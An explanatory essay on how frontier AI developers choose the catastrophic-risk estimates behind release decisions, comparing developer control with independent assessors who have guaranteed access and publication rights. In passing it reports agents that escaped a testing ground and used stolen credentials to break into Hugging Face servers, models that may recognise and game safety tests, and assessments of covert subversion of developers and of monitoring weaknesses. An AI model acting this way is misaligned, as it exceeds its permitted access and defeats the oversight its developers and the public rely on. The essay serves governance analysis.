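# Conflicts of interest when AI developers choose the risk estimates behind release decisions

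## How catastrophic-risk estimates enter a release decision, and who chooses them

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, try to judge before each release whether the new model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, a cyberattack on critical systems, or an AI system that people can no longer control. A risk estimate is a judgment, in numbers or words, of how likely that is. A release decision is the developer's decision to deploy the model, to the public or inside the company. Estimates for the same model can come from the developer's own staff, independent academics, and outside assessors, which are organisations other than the developer that test a model or review the developer's risk argument. These estimates can differ widely. Under the three companies' own policies, the developer chooses which of them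 the decision will rest on, though it also stands to profit from the release.

### From first test to launch

OpenAI's September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra is a convenient example because the company publicly revised its view of the model along the way.

The process begins with tests of what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 account of how it complies with Californian and European law, has three tiers of cyber-offence ability. A model in the lowest tier offers little more than public resources do. A model in the highest can, with tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack from start to finish given only a broad goal. Staff first run automated tests that serve as proxies for these abilities. A weak result can help rule out a higher tier, but a strong one does not prove that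 the model has reached it, so staff also use attacks by human experts, consultations and costly third-party tests.

People then judge the risk. OpenAI calls this step "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and the evidence includes opinions on how sound the tests were. In August 2026 the company judged that Astra might have reached Critical, the top level in its older Preparedness Framework. Many Astra-related workloads stopped until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*.

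When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. But it added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The developer next writes a risk report, arguing that the risk from its models is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misalignment (models acting on aims that their developers did not intend) on eight claims. Three of these are that the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment which nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment, if it exists, is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. These phrases are the risk estimates, and readers who assign different numbers to them will reach different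 figures for the overall risk.

A review body inside the company then weighs the evidence. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own safety leaders, assesses whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the panel can recommend deployment, more testing or stronger protections to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. According to AFP, Astra began to reach selected customers on 3 September, two days after OpenAI announced the Critical rating.

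A public launch is also rarely a model's first deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research in sealed-off environments and external release. Staff may have worked with a model for some time before the public hears of it.

### Who may overrule whom

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that executives can approve or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the executives' decisions, which the board could reverse. Outside experts have a weaker role, since OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit" their input. The company also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it decides for itself what is acceptable and whether the model complies. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework,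 so these arrangements may change.

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, internal experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of the policy) then make "the ultimate determination" on both the assessment and any deployment that follows. Ordinarily, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, after deciding.

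One exception dates from February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy. Both the board and the Trust must now approve the risk report if a major part of the case for proceeding is that the model adds little danger to what other companies' models already create. The rewrite made room for this argument from marginal risk. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The company now argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, so it has separated what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy still firmly commits Anthropic to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, or strong evidence that all competitors at that level have strong safety measures. Otherwise, it says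 it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the capability condition as a very high bar. Anthropic's officers and governing bodies decide whether a report meets these conditions, although since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to ask for a review. Reviewers have 30 days to comment and may publish their disagreement, but they cannot stop a release, and Anthropic may act before the review is finished.

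Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in 2025, defines critical capability levels, points at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. When a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case before an external launch, and a governance body inside the company decides whether that case is adequate. None of the three frameworks binds the developer to an outside judgment.

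### What counts as a conflict of interest

A person making a judgment has a conflict of interest if they gain from one answer, even if they judge well. A judge has one, for example, when a company whose shares she owns comes before her court. Executives who approve a model's release also have one, because releasing it improves revenue, share prices and standing against rivals. The stakes can be immediate, as in November 2026, when Anthropic was approaching a stock-market listing (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

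Someone with a conflict of interest may distort an estimate on purpose, for example by hiding a test result or assuring a reviewer that a safeguard works while knowing it does not. Penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers can deter this, and access to internal documents can expose it.

Sincere but motivated judgment is harder to deal with than lying. Suppose a test suggests that a model could help to design a pathogen. Staff who hope to ship next week look for faults in the test and find a real one, since most tests have some. They run a corrected version and get a reassuring result, and nobody looks as hard for faults in that version. The resulting risk estimate is too low even though everyone reported what they believe, so a penalty for lying would not have prevented the error. An assessor whose grants or reputation depend on finding danger can overestimate risk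 in the same way.

### Where selection happens

Selection of estimates can therefore tilt a decision without anyone altering a single estimate. It can happen at five points.

Developers first choose which dangers to study. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. Its approach to harmful manipulation remains exploratory, and it expects to handle much of that risk by monitoring after release. It also acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Anthropic is concerned about automated research in AI, energy, robotics and weapons, but for now evaluates only automated AI research. These priorities are defensible, but leaving a danger without an estimate has the same effect on the total as estimating its risk at zero.

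The developer then chooses its outside reviewers. Anthropic requires them to have expertise, to hold no financial interest in the company, and not to depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms for their revenue and success. The Trust must approve them, but the company draws up the list. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported in October 2026 that experts doubted the independence of evaluators at both OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies choose them. Anthropic's own model, Claude, also reviewed the assessment, and the August risk report includes that review.

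An assessor's honest estimate might double or halve if they learned a relevant fact they had not been shown. In a full external review, Anthropic shares everything except what it must withhold to obey the law or preserve its legal rights, but it may divide the sections among several reviewers, so no single outsider necessarily reads the whole argument. At least 200 employees receive the complete text. Access is limited even for embedded assessors, who are outside staff working inside the developer with some of the access employees have. NDTV reported that the six people from the evaluation nonprofit METR who work inside Anthropic are not allowed to see model architecture or customer data.

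Once the estimates arrive, someone decides which are credible enough to count when a release is checked against a risk limit, the level of estimated risk above which a model should not be released. The estimates that count form the admissible range. None of the three developers publishes a rule for setting this range. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment", which leaves open how much weight each piece of evidence gets, and it includes outside experts' recommendations in its written justification "as available and appropriate". An executive can read a worrying estimate carefully, decide it rests on a mistake, and set it aside without breaking any rule.

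The last step is publication, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding some material: it would help malicious actors, or it is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are valid, but a company could also use them to leave out an embarrassing passage. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly. However, under its narrowest arrangement with evaluators, they can publish only with its approval, and Reuters reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Readers of the final document usually cannot tell whether the developer also asked someone else and left out their answer, a practice known in credit markets as rating shopping.

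### Why one estimate can decide the matter

The choice of whose estimate to use would matter less if events soon showed who was right. A bank that underestimates defaults finds out within a few years. AI catastrophes have no past record from which to estimate their frequency and no agreed model from which to calculate it, a condition that decision theorists call deep uncertainty. Even ten releases without a catastrophe would barely help an observer choose between an estimate of 0.02% per release and one of 2%. That outcome has a probability of 99.8% under the lower estimate and about 82% under the higher one, so an observer who began evenly split between them should now favour the lower one by only 55 to 45.

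Experts disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe from AI. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The answers date from late 2023 and concern AI as a whole, so they can't be used as estimates of the risk from a single model. They do show that a developer can find many qualified people who give a low estimate and many who give a high one.

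Suppose a developer's risk limit is 0.1%, although none of the three developers states its limit as a probability. Three competent estimators assess a model and put the risk at 0.02%, 0.08% and 2%.

| Rule for combining the estimates | All three count | The 2% estimate is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 2%: no release | 0.08%: release |
| Average | 0.7%: no release | 0.05%: release |
| Median | 0.08%: release | 0.05%: release |

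Under the worst-case rule or the average, the decision depends entirely on whether the developer counts the third person's estimate. Even a low weight on her estimate can block release. If the developer takes a weighted average and trusts the other two equally, the result exceeds the limit once her weight passes about 2.6%, so the developer must be more than 97% sure that she is wrong to release under that rule.

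The model passes either way if the developer uses the median. But it would also pass if the third estimator had said 50%, so a single high estimate has no effect, however well founded. Adding a fourth person who agrees with the third would raise the median to 1.04%, well over the limit, so the result still depends on a choice, now of who sits on the panel rather than which answers count.

There can be good reasons to exclude the 2% estimate. Its author may have tested an early version of the model, or assumed an attack that the safeguards now block. A rule that always used the highest estimate would let anyone with a carelessly high one block a release. Someone therefore has to decide which estimates count, and that person's choice will often determine whether the model is released.

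### Four views

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asked who audits risk reports and who decides whether they are good enough. There are four main answers. The first is that the developer should choose the estimate, since it knows the model best. The second is that the developer should choose, but outside assessors should be guaranteed access and the right to publish. The third is that a licensed or public body should choose; Anthropic itself writes that third parties should ideally determine which safety arguments are adequate, and its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legal requirements for risk assessment and auditing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The fourth is that an insurer should back the estimate and pay if it proves too low. Supporters of these views disagree on four questions of fact: whether choosing and paying for an estimate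 biases it, whether experts' financial ties change their verdicts, whether developers' own estimates have so far been too low, and whether anyone else is independent and competent enough to do better.

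## The case for leaving the choice with the developer

Most people who want developers to keep the choice still think outside assessors should advise them. The developer would decide when to consult the assessors and how much weight to give their findings. The fullest account of this arrangement comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

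The White House also favours self-regulation. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The signatories agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. The auditor's task is to assess whether the company's controls work as intended, not to estimate the chance of a catastrophe or approve a release, so the company still chooses the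 risk estimates.

### Where outside assessors fit

In its August 2025 report on third-party assessment, the Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage process run by the developer's own staff. They first assess the model's capabilities to see whether it has crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards. Staff then assess whether the safeguards work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

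Outsiders can contribute at either stage. They may confirm the staff's findings by rerunning a test, or by checking whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. They may challenge the findings with their own methods, as METR and Apollo Research (another evaluation group) do, or by attacking the safeguards as a criminal would. They may also add expertise the company lacks. The Forum says such assessments "complement – but do not replace" the company's own safety processes.

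The developer decides which of these it needs. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a danger threshold, while a model near or past one might also benefit from independent testing. But the developer judges how near the model is from its own capability assessment. If staff underestimate the model's capabilities, the company may also order too little outside scrutiny to catch the mistake.

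The Forum recognises that internal reasoning can go wrong in this way. It wants reviewers to look for flaws such as "selective use of supportive data while dismissing contradictory findings". But a reviewer can find that flaw only if the developer commissions a review of the whole argument.

### Five arguments

Developers know their models best. Their staff trained the model, watched it fail and know which tests it has seen before. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example from the launch of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's staff tried to retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or cyberattacks, to find out whether an attacker could do so. Few organisations outside the major developers have the computing infrastructure and skills for this experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and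 results over several weeks rather than repeat the experiment. It changed the retraining process in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the others.

The example shows that developers sometimes have to run the tests. It is weaker evidence that they should also make the final choice, since the reviewers found gaps that OpenAI's staff had left. Developers also lack some of the knowledge that a risk estimate requires. In its *FMF Response* (2025), a submission to the White House, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that the US government has unique expertise and intelligence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An engineer may know exactly what a model can explain about a pathogen but have little idea how hard the remaining laboratory work would be.

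Developers also cannot share some of their evidence widely. A full account of a safeguard could teach an attacker how to get round it, and test results may contain usable attack instructions. Even *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026), which argues for external audits, grants that many safety details are "legitimately confidential". Companies also share less if they fear that what they disclose will bring penalties, lawsuits or an advantage to a rival, according to the Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. If outsiders could use a worrying test result to block a launch, staff might become less willing to show it to them.

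The need for secrecy is a good reason not to publish everything, but a few people with security clearance could still choose the risk estimates. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends standard levels of access, with time limits and no more data than the task requires, so that security concerns do not delay safety-critical evaluation.

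Outside review may also be too slow. The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can do rigorous assessments, few experts combine AI skills with knowledge of a field such as biosecurity, and the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that using trusted relationships would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch" (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He was speaking about channels for sharing threat information, but the same reasoning applies to release decisions. Meserole also wants defenders to get advanced cyber abilities before attackers do. Delay can increase risk, because a long review could keep a useful model from hospitals and water companies while criminals use a similar one from elsewhere.

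The weight this deserves depends on why review is slow. A shortage of assessors would ease if more people trained for the work. A lack of good tests is harder to fix, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. But that problem also affects the developer's staff, so it is no reason to trust their estimate more. Developers also control their own pace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model", a day after it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.

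A fourth argument is that responsibility should stay with whoever acts. The accord's signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's AI task force, said of models that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. If an outside body chose the estimate and a disaster followed, the developer could point to the body's approval and the body could blame the developer's data, so each would have had less reason to be careful.

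Yet people are often responsible for an activity without setting its limits. A driver is responsible for a crash but doesn't choose the speed limit. Clayton himself wants to avoid "holding people back", but his task force is considering whether to make developers report incidents. A company held responsible after a catastrophe may also be unable to repair the harm. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions, and called for strong legal liability and regulation.

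The fifth argument is that developers already have a reason to estimate carefully, because bad estimates hurt their reputations and expose them to liability. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that public promises give the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, grounds to act against a company that breaks them. If something goes wrong, audit records would also help courts tell recklessness from an honest accident.

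These penalties work best for failures that are visible and small enough for the company to pay for. In one such case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing in 2026. Clayton said the government immediately told the company to help patch the affected systems. But an estimate of catastrophic risk can be ten times too low for years without anything happening to expose the error.

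A company can lose no more than it is worth if a catastrophe happens. Take a company worth $500 billion that expects to earn $10 billion from releasing a model, where a catastrophe would cost the world $5 trillion. Even if courts always made it pay all it could, the release would be profitable on average at any risk below 2%. If the $10 billion were also the whole benefit to society, the release would be worthwhile only below 0.2%. Between those figures, the company gains on average at everyone else's expense, even if its risk estimate is accurate. It also has little reason to pay for a better estimate, because it would release the model whether the risk was 0.3% or 1.5%.

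The liability argument is also in tension with the one about sensitive evidence. If fear of lawsuits is strong enough to make companies estimate carefully, it may also discourage them from writing down or sharing bad news.

### Checks inside the company

Supporters of developer control expect someone other than the product manager to approve a product. One check is a safety committee separate from the product team, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. It can correct for the enthusiasm of a team that has spent months preparing a launch, and ask for another test when the first was poor. But its members are employees, and executives can reject their advice.

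Under the accord, a board committee above the executives receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, which makes it harder for management to bury an unwelcome finding. The committee must also see that the company fixes the problems. But its directors still depend largely on what others choose to measure and report, and the full board oversees the company's commercial success as well as its safety.

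Staff may know about problems that never reach either committee. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees report a safety concern anonymously. The compliance team reviews it with experts and can pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. The company forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith, and employees may go to outside authorities without telling OpenAI. This gives staff a way around a manager who would rather not hear a concern. But the team reviews whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. If executives saw a high risk estimate and rejected it, the compliance team could still find that the process had worked.

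The outside authorities named in the policy are government bodies, so the status of private assessors is less clear. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason, one of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and a reporting channel is of little use if staff are too afraid to use it.

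Published reports let outsiders compare a company's reasoning with what happens later. The gpt-oss report went further than most by showing which advice OpenAI had declined. But OpenAI still controls much of what outsiders see. It reviews and approves assessors' publications, saying this protects confidential information and ensures accuracy. Its standard contract terms also treat the assessor's own work as confidential unless an exception applies.

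### Can a company grade itself?

The main objection is that none of this makes a company a credible judge of its own product. In *US AI accord*, Kumari describes the concern that the developer both creates its technology and is the primary assessor of it. Critics told CNBC that letting AI companies write the rules was like asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis, or letting drug companies sell medicines without clearance.

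Supporters reply that outsiders also check companies' assessments. OpenAI says that outside assessments provide "additional protections against self-confirmation" and that it never makes payment depend on the result. The Cato Institute sees the auditor as a skilled critic who tests the company's claims, and it wants developers to remain free to choose that auditor because it thinks government licensing would be rigid and would slow innovation. It also warns that vague enforcement powers would let an administration punish companies with little justification. On this view, giving the choice to officials may only replace the company's conflict of interest with theirs.

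This is a fair warning about the alternatives, but it leaves much of the objection unanswered. A fixed fee stops an assessor from earning more for a favourable report, but the assessor may still hope to be hired again. The accord also sets no common auditor or testing method, as Kumari notes, so a company can choose both and then decide what the findings mean for the release. Some developers seem willing to give up part of that freedom. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment.

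Whether developers should keep the choice therefore depends on four factual claims. The first is that their knowledge of a model improves their estimates more than their stake in its release distorts them. The second is that safety committees and boards can stop a launch that executives want, and do so when the evidence is bad enough. The third is that competent outsiders are so scarce or slow that waiting for them would do more harm than the mistakes they would catch. The fourth is that the prospect of lawsuits and lost customers makes developers more careful before a release, because a penalty afterwards cannot undo a catastrophe.

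## The case for outside assessors with guaranteed access and the right to publish

A second group would let developers keep choosing their assessors but limit what developers can do to them afterwards. Assessors would have a guaranteed right to see the evidence and to publish conclusions the developer dislikes. In the earlier example of three estimators, executives could still set aside the 2% estimate, but its author could publish it with her reasons, and customers, officials and the developer's own staff would know that the executives had overruled her.

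Several nonprofits that work on assessing AI companies hold this view, including METR, the research laboratory Transluce, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which develops standards for audits. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed much of it. Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*. The White House accord, which included a pledge of an outside auditor, followed later that month.

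### What an assessor can learn from inside

Outside testing predates these promises. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models with their own methods, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But a test only shows how a model behaves in situations the tester thought of. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to draw conclusions about other settings.

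Suppose a model refuses in every test to sabotage its developer's work. It may have no tendency to sabotage it, or its training may have included so many similar tests that it learned to recognise them. An assessor who has only the finished model can't easily tell which. One who can also search the training data has a better chance, and what she finds could greatly raise or lower her estimate of the risk.

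Embedded assessors would also watch the company itself. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys models, talk to employees, and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. No test of a model could show whether the company keeps those commitments. Embedding also helps assessors examine models that only the company's staff are using. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before a public launch is not enough, because a model can already be dangerous at that stage.

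Some evidence suggests that even short visits find problems insiders have missed. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities are the easiest findings for an outsider to convince a company of, though, because engineers can reproduce them. Executives can more easily reject an estimate such as a 2% chance of catastrophe, which nobody can check that way.

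### Rules to keep assessors independent

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, is AVERI's main proposal. It defines an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to confidential information. It grades audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest grade is a time-limited check of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

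AEF-1, a companion standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the Forum, so for now the assessors are largely setting their own standards.

AVERI's proposals and AEF-1 together address four ways an assessor's interests can become tied to a developer's. The simplest remedy is for the assessor to disclose its ties. This lets readers discount its report, but the assessor still has the same reasons to please the company.

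A cap on the share of an assessor's revenue that comes from any one client goes further, because an assessor that earns most of its income from one developer can't afford to lose the contract. The cap is hard to meet in a market with so few buyers. If it were 15% and an assessor's only clients were six large developers, each would supply about 17% of its revenue on average, so at least one would exceed the cap. To comply, the assessor would need other income, such as donations or government money.

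A ban on equity stops assessors from profiting when a release raises the developer's share price. Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between an assessor and a company it assesses, so that they aren't tempted to write a lenient report about a company they are about to join. These rules shrink the pool of recruits, because many of the people who understand large training runs learned about them at a developer.

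None of these rules removes an assessor's hope of being hired again. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter in which evaluators ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

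### The arrangements of autumn 2026

Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third tier adds access like an employee's. METR is the only organisation in it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

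Anthropic's staff may tell METR's six embedded assessors whatever they would tell a colleague who works on misalignment risk, except for customer data, model architecture and legally privileged material. The six are separated from the rest of METR, and only they may use what they learn. Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison does not extend to how the assessors are selected, because a bank does not choose its examiners.

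OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, according to thezvi. Apollo Research has the most ambitious task, which is to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. A developer's risk report rests on claims like these, so the case for a low risk estimate would weaken if Apollo rejected one.

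Goodfire will act more like a consultant. Its specialists in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will help monitor and debug training and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

In the table, a dash marks a term that is unconfirmed.

| Assessor | Chosen by | Who pays | Scope and duration | Access to staff and records | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
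| METR | Anthropic | METR, under the plan of September | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Similar to an employee's, with three exclusions | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | — | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Limited to the task | Anthropic must approve |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | Tests of models and safeguards | Similar to an employee's, as planned in September | Not settled in September |
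| Apollo Research | OpenAI | — | Whether models could covertly subvert their developer; four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information |
| METR | OpenAI | — | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | — |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Transluce pays its staff; OpenAI pays for computing | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety documents | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information |
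| Goodfire | OpenAI | — | Monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's staff; Goodfire will publish some findings |

Developers still pay for some of this work. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture and has discussed pilots that nonprofits would fund themselves. In the long term, Anthropic wants the money to come from the state or from a pooled fund that would leave no assessor dependent on the company it assesses. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which averages at least $400 million a year between them. By comparison, METR, a nonprofit, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Without pooled funding, assessors that take developers' money may be able to hire far more people than those that refuse it.

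### When an employee tells an assessor something

Much of what an embedded assessor learns will come from conversations, and Apollo's agreement has a rule for these. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone switched off the monitoring system for two days of a training run. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can ask OpenAI to formally attest that it happened, and can include it in the report if OpenAI does.

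If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can look for its own proof. A two-day gap in the monitoring logs would probably be enough, if Apollo has access to those logs. Apollo could then report the gap without an attestation, though OpenAI might still ask it to remove confidential details. Without such proof, Apollo leaves the engineer's remark out of the report. It may still say that OpenAI declined to attest to something, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

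The rule has a reasonable purpose, since the engineer may be wrong or repeating a rumour, and staff might talk more freely if a casual remark can't be published. But a reader who learns that OpenAI declined an attestation can't tell whether the matter was trivial. If the remark raised the assessor's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, she would have to defend the higher figure without citing her main reason for it, and executives could call it unsupported.

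Redaction happens after the assessor has a draft. Anthropic can require METR to remove passages in the agreed categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed content. METR had already done something similar for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), when its staff read the unredacted report and then discussed the redactions in the public version.

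OpenAI's agreement with Transluce lets the company request broader redactions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that these may cover intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could describe almost anything an assessor learns inside a company. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can also take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee will receive the full findings, so a redacted warning would still reach people who oversee the executives' decisions.

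Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its staff will have access to at least one. The public would therefore see no estimate from Transluce for a decision to deploy a model inside the company.

Developers worry that embedded staff could carry secrets to rivals. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Reuters reported that one safeguard under discussion in October was to have company employees watch the assessors at work. Few engineers would criticise their managers with colleagues watching, and METR has proposed private interviews with staff.

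Another idea was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but make companies harder to compare. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and each developer had to approve any of its non-public facts that METR published.

Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for control over publication in early October, and Reuters reported that Anthropic's position in some talks softened between the 5th and the 8th. Anthropic said that it was not seeking such control in all of its discussions, and that it reserved approval rights for cases where the evaluators were new to its systems. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. A week later Anthropic announced that it had no veto over METR's reports.

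### The Hugging Face investigation

The best evidence of how such terms work in practice comes from an investigation that preceded them. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing ground. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood to investigate.

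According to Reuters, the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If OpenAI had held them to the original schedule, they would have had to write their report from incomplete records. A right to return and ask for more can matter as much as the list of documents in the first agreement. Transluce can request further access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

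OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report and commented on the draft. METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the comments, but said they had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

They also acknowledged that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This admission is difficult for supporters of this view. Rules on fees, shares and future jobs would not remove the pressure, because it came from the developer's freedom not to invite anyone next time. Longer contracts that the developer could not end early would help, since an assessor on a six-week pilot is thinking about renewal almost from the start.

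### The dispute over OpenAI's promise

On 12 September Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in expanding access for outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Anthropic had promised access comparable to an employee's, and critics of OpenAI's November pilots say Altman pledged the same.

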